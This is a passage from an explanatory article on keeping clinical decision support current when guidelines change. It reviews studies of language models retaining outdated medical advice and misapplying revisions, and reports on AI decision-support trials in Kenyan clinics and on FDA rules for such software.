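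The registry association suggests letting each jurisdiction or organization choose a schedule, and showing clinicians the source of every recommendation. A doctor who sees "overdue (Academy)" can at least explain to a parent why the pharmacy's system gives a different recommendation. But Coyle notes that some systems can't run more than one schedule, and that updating them for each variation is expensive. A hospital with such a system has to use one source for all vaccines or edit the recommendations for individual vaccines by hand.

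When children move or visit several clinics, registries can limit the confusion by sending the date and product of each dose, so that the receiving clinic can run its own forecast. A clinic that receives only the label "up to date" unknowingly relies on the sender's choice of schedule. For the girl born in September 2025, the dose records would show the clinic that she has had no COVID-19 vaccine, and it would apply whichever recommendation it has adopted.

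## Language models working from revised guidelines

A language model can process a guideline written in ordinary prose, so a hospital could give it the revised text and have it identify the changes. If this were reliable, nobody would need to rewrite rules after a revision. Someone would still have to choose which text to use, such as which vaccine schedule to follow. But the model might replace much of the reading and programming that took 11 hours in Philadelphia.

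To give current advice from a revised guideline, a model has to find the right version, recognize what changed, and apply the full change to the patient, without reverting to outdated advice from its training. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and models are much better at some than at others.

### What models remember

A model learns from old medical papers as well as new ones. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (September 2025) tested how often models give outdated answers. They collected 512 questions on which a later review from Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials, had changed the conclusion of an earlier one. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, while a 2019 review concluded that they may help. Eight models released between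 2023 and January 2025 had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" from memory. They gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time.

A model choosing at random among three answers would pick the outdated one 33% of the time, so that result is less alarming than it sounds. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, published in May 2026) gives better evidence that models retain old advice. It uses TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions written from pairs of old and new guidelines. Each question has one answer that fits the new guideline, one that fits the old guideline, two that fit neither, and "I don't know".

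One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist and signs of diabetes. Under the 2022 Korean guideline she is not obese, because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement confirms excess fat, and she has clinical obesity because of her diabetes and fatty liver.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the other two wrong answers a combined 2.9%. If its mistakes had been guesses, it would have chosen those two about twice as often as the outdated answer, so most of its wrong choices came from advice that had once been right.

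The two studies' results seem to conflict. Six of the eight models that Vladika and colleagues tested matched the outdated conclusions better than the current ones, whereas GPT-5's answers in the other study matched the current guideline much more often than the outdated one. GPT-5 is newer, which may explain the difference, and picking a specific treatment from a list may also be easier than judging whether the evidence for it is sufficient.

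Both studies found that models do worse on recent knowledge. In TempoMed-Bench, accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. A likely reason is that older advice has had more time to spread. Vladika and colleagues found that earlier Cochrane reviews appeared more often in OLMo 2's training data, which is public. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's answers reflect every guideline published before its training data ended.

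### Finding the right version

Sometimes a doctor needs the old guideline, for example to judge whether a treatment given in 2022 was reasonable at the time. When Guan and colleagues asked models for the older recommendation by year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one.

In another test, the team asked models whether a recommendation was in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. To be correct, a model had to accept the old advice up to the year the guideline changed and the new advice from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, apparently two out of 55. A model that confuses two editions of one guideline might also confuse two vaccine schedules that are in force at once.

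Guan and colleagues let the model search for the guideline using two sets of search tools for biomedical research, ToolUniverse and Biomni, with mixed results.

| Model | No search | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, current guideline | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5, current guideline | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5, older guideline | 37.7% | 51.9% | 43.6% |

These figures are uncertain because the paper reports an accuracy of 79.7% without search for GPT-5 here, but 70.7% in its main comparison. That difference is larger than any gain from searching for the current guideline.

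In one failure, the model found the correct guideline but still answered incorrectly. It had also run a general web search, and the team thinks the extra documents conflicted with the guideline. A hospital could avoid this by restricting the model to a small library of hospital-approved guideline versions. Someone would then have to add each revision and remove the text it replaces, as hospitals are supposed to do with order sets.

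### Teaching a model the new advice

Another option is to retrain the model when a guideline changes. In August 2026, *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, a study led by the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, compared several ways of updating a small model, Qwen3-4B, with current cancer guidelines. The study tested the model on 1,992 cases in which it had to work out the stage of a patient's cancer. It also used tasks based on clinicians' conversations with AI to check whether the update had damaged the model's other abilities.

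| Method | Cancer stages correct | Score on clinicians' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Retraining, best format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Supplying retrieved text | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Editing stored facts, two methods | 57.9% and 63.8% | 0.087 and 0.099 |

The best retraining format presented several similar cases with one shared list of answers, so the model had to learn what distinguished them. Supplying text helped a little with cancer stages but made the model worse at the other tasks. Editing individual facts did even more damage. In a rule-based system, by contrast, a programmer can change one threshold without altering any other rule.

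GPT-5 gained more from one of the search tools than Qwen3-4B did from retrieved text, perhaps because extra text distracts a small model more easily. Size also matters more generally, since Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, staged 67.3% of the cancers correctly with no special training, more than the best retrained version of Qwen3-4B.

The study also showed that tests can become outdated. After retraining, the model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on an older set of lung cancer questions, but its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on current lung cancer cases. The older answer key still reflected superseded guidelines, so some answers that were correct under current guidelines counted as wrong. A hospital that tests its model with last year's cases could likewise score correct new advice as wrong and reject the update.

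### Applying a revision

A model may misapply a revision even when given the correct text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (October 2026), using a benchmark called ChronoEvo. It contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations from 275 series of guidelines, including 541 new recommendations and changes to doses, thresholds, eligible patients and the strength of advice. The team started from guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected, so ChronoEvo is not fully independent of their benchmark.

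ChronoEvo tests models under three conditions. In the first, the model gets only the topic and must state the current recommendation from memory. In the second, it also gets the old recommendation. In the third, called full evidence, it gets the old recommendation, supporting passages from the new guideline and the year of each, and must write the updated recommendation. The paper gives its main results only for full evidence, so they don't show how much the new text helped.

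A grader then judges three things about each answer. Recognition means that it reflects the direction of the change. Clinical correctness means that it is consistent with the new advice. Full incorporation means that it includes every clinically important part of the change. The US Task Force's aspirin advice can illustrate the difference. In 2016 it recommended aspirin for certain people aged 50 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%. The 2022 revision made this an individual decision for those aged 40 to 59, subject to their bleeding risk and willingness to take a daily tablet. A grader might judge four invented answers like this:

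| Answer | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all of the 2022 advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out the willingness to take aspirin daily | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves out the risk of bleeding | Yes | No | No |
| Recommends aspirin to everyone at 10% risk aged 50 to 59 | No | No | No |

The second answer would probably do no harm, because a patient who doesn't want a daily tablet can refuse it. The third could lead a doctor to offer aspirin to someone with a history of stomach bleeding. Both answers reflect the change, so both would pass a test that checks only whether the model recognized it.

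Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models. In the table, a number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
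| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

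Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left out or distorted an important part of the change in 22.1% of its answers, and about 144 of the 1,709 (8.4%) were clinically wrong. Larger models did better, but Qwen3-32B fully incorporated only 4.7 percentage points more of the changes than Qwen3-4B, which is one-eighth its size. The two MedGemma models, which Google adapted for medicine, did no better than general models of similar size. More capable models than GPT-5.6 Sol have come out since and would probably make fewer mistakes.

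A guideline revision usually changes several recommendations at once; the 2014 palivizumab statement made important changes to seven. If Sol's errors were independent, it would have about a 54% chance of getting all seven clinically correct (0.916 to the seventh power) and a 17% chance of fully incorporating all seven changes. Errors probably cluster in the harder revisions, so the true chances may be somewhat higher.

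### Where the answers went wrong

The team studied Qwen3-4B's errors in more detail. When a guideline replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognized 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully. About 6% of its answers kept outdated advice. This was most common (10.7%) when a revision changed how strong or certain the advice was. People make this kind of mistake too, as in AHRQ's example of the aspirin rule.

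Zeng and colleagues did not give the same task to doctors or programmers, so we can't tell whether Sol is more or less reliable than the people who now update rules. The Philadelphia team, for example, admitted that they might have missed a change.

The team also tried telling Qwen3-4B to give the new text priority over the old recommendation. The share of clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, and the share that retained outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully incorporated the new advice barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, and that difference could be due to chance. The instruction may make the model less likely to repeat old advice without helping it account for every condition in the new advice. The team did not try this on any other model.

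A hospital could also leave the old recommendation out of the model's instructions. ChronoEvo includes it because the task is to revise it, but a doctor asking about a patient needs only the current advice. Earlier conclusions can influence a model even when they are irrelevant. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave a small model the same data on intensive care patients but varied the previous estimate of their risk of needing a ventilator. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. A patient's notes often contain earlier conclusions and treatment plans, so removing an old guideline from the library would not remove all outdated advice.

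### AI graders and two surgeons

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, did most of the grading in ChronoEvo. It also extracted the changes from the guidelines and checked them, so an early misreading could go uncaught at every stage. It might also favour answers that resemble its own, and the three best models all come from OpenAI. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade Qwen3-4B's answers again, and the two graders agreed on full incorporation in 88.5% of cases. However, both graders are OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes.

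As a more independent check, two surgeons graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 277 recognized the change, 238 were clinically correct and 156 fully incorporated the change. GPT-5 agreed with them on full incorporation for 85.3% of the answers, but it passed slightly more overall, 57.3% compared with the surgeons' 52.0%. The 77.9% for Sol may therefore be a little too high. However, the surgeons specialized in orthopedics and heart surgery, and the answers covered many other fields.

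The surgeons judged 83 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically correct and 61 incorrect. Only 62 of all 300 answers were clinically incorrect, so nearly every incorrect answer was also incomplete. A hospital that checked answers for missing conditions would therefore find most of the incorrect ones, but it would also flag many correct ones.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

ChronoEvo's models revise written recommendations and are not used with patients. The best evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's first decision support, in 2019 and 2020, used decision trees for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support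 for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. But the trees covered only a small part of what clinical officers see in a day.

In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on a patient's record when the clinician pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They found that 99% of the responses fully or mostly matched local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. Only 14 responses failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones fully or mostly matched them. A response can follow the guideline for the assumed diagnosis and still miss a more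 serious one.

Some of the AI's errors came from a lack of local knowledge. It misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. The same problem limited the AI that proposed edits to Vanderbilt's order sets.

Clinicians followed harmful advice, at least in part, in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). By contrast, the AI reduced an existing risk in only 118 of the 547 records where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern (22%). This comparison may exaggerate how readily clinicians accept bad advice. In many of the most serious cases, the AI had agreed with a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician who changed nothing counted as following the advice. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

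### Better notes, similar outcomes

Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician can open, and a red alert requires the clinician to read and acknowledge it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

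Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about six fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100 visits). The doctors rated what clinicians had written, so fuller notes may explain part of the improvement. When staff phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they felt no better, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

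A larger trial followed from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit or a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

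Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, and neither establishes a benefit. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall.

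The notes improved, as in the earlier study. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Antibiotic prescribing for fever did not change measurably. Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital across both groups, but independent reviewers linked none of these events to the AI.

Reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. In the earlier study, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The trial added neither, which may partly explain the weaker result.

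Neither study tested what happens when a guideline changes. In both, staff had adapted the AI's instructions to Kenyan guidelines, and Korom and colleagues report including a written summary of the relevant ones. If the health ministry changed its recommended malaria treatment, someone at Penda would have to edit that summary and any examples based on the old treatment. Prose is easier to edit than code, but the effects of an edit are harder to predict. In one consultation that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, the AI's advice echoed the wording of its instructions instead of addressing what the patient needed.

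### What the FDA regulates

In the United States, the FDA must authorize many kinds of medical software before companies can sell them. A 2016 law exempts decision support that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, such as electrocardiograms. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. An AI that renewed prescriptions without a doctor would not qualify for this exemption.

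In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. The 2022 version had treated software as a regulated device if it recommended one specific treatment instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps guideline-based software, because guidelines often recommend a single treatment.

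The condition about independent review is harder for a language model to meet than for a coded rule, which can show what it checked. A model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. If the answer leaves out an exception for bleeding, a doctor can't tell that from the answer alone. Showing the guideline's full recommendation beside the answer would help, if the doctor has time to read it.

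If software counts as a device, a significant change to it normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A law passed in December 2022 created a faster alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on using it for AI. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

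A company could propose such a plan for replacing a guideline with its next edition. Nobody knows what the next edition will recommend, so the company could not write all the test cases in advance, but it could specify who will write them, how many they will write for each changed recommendation, and what score the model must reach. ChronoEvo's results suggest that the plan should require tests of full incorporation, not just recognition. Adding advice on a new disease might change the intended use and so require a new submission.

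This route does not cover exempt software, whose maker can change the model or its instructions without FDA review. Kenya's medical device regulator likewise decided that Penda's tool was outside its scope. In both cases, testing after an update is mainly up to the developer and the clinics.

### Testing a model after each revision

Testing a language model takes much more work than testing a rule. In Philadelphia, two people tested the revised palivizumab rules in two hours. They could check each condition separately, and the rules would always give the same answer for the same data. A language model's answer can change with the wording of a patient's notes, and sometimes between two identical requests. The Kenyan trial used a setting that keeps variation between identical requests low, but it does not remove the effect of wording.

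A hospital that wants to be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 cases would need to test it on about 3,000 realistic cases and find no dangerous answers. At two minutes per answer, a doctor would need 100 hours to check them. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of this work after each guideline revision and whenever the model's developer changed it. An AI grader would be much faster, but GPT-5 disagreed with the surgeons about clinical correctness in about 10% of cases, so it could not confirm an error rate of one in 1,000.

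Guidelines may also start to change more often. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps experts find, assess and summarize evidence for new recommendations. The system took an average of 162 minutes per clinical question, including 47 minutes of the experts' time. When the team removed the experts, agreement with published ratings of the evidence fell from 86% to 69%. If guideline panels can work this quickly, hospitals will have more revisions to test.

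Whether a model is worth this trouble depends on what the hospital would use otherwise. Replacing an up-to-date rule with a model brings new errors and little gain. But if nobody has updated the rule for two years, or no rule covers the patient's condition, a model that is clinically correct nine times in ten may well be better. Penda's clinical officers often had no rule to follow, since the decision trees covered only some common conditions.

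A hospital can also use the model only when a guideline changes. The model compares the old and new versions and drafts new rules, an expert checks each rule against the full text, and the software then runs the approved rules unchanged until the next revision. A model could do in minutes some of the work that took hours in Philadelphia. The expert would still need as long to check the interpretation, and perhaps longer, because an incomplete draft can look finished.
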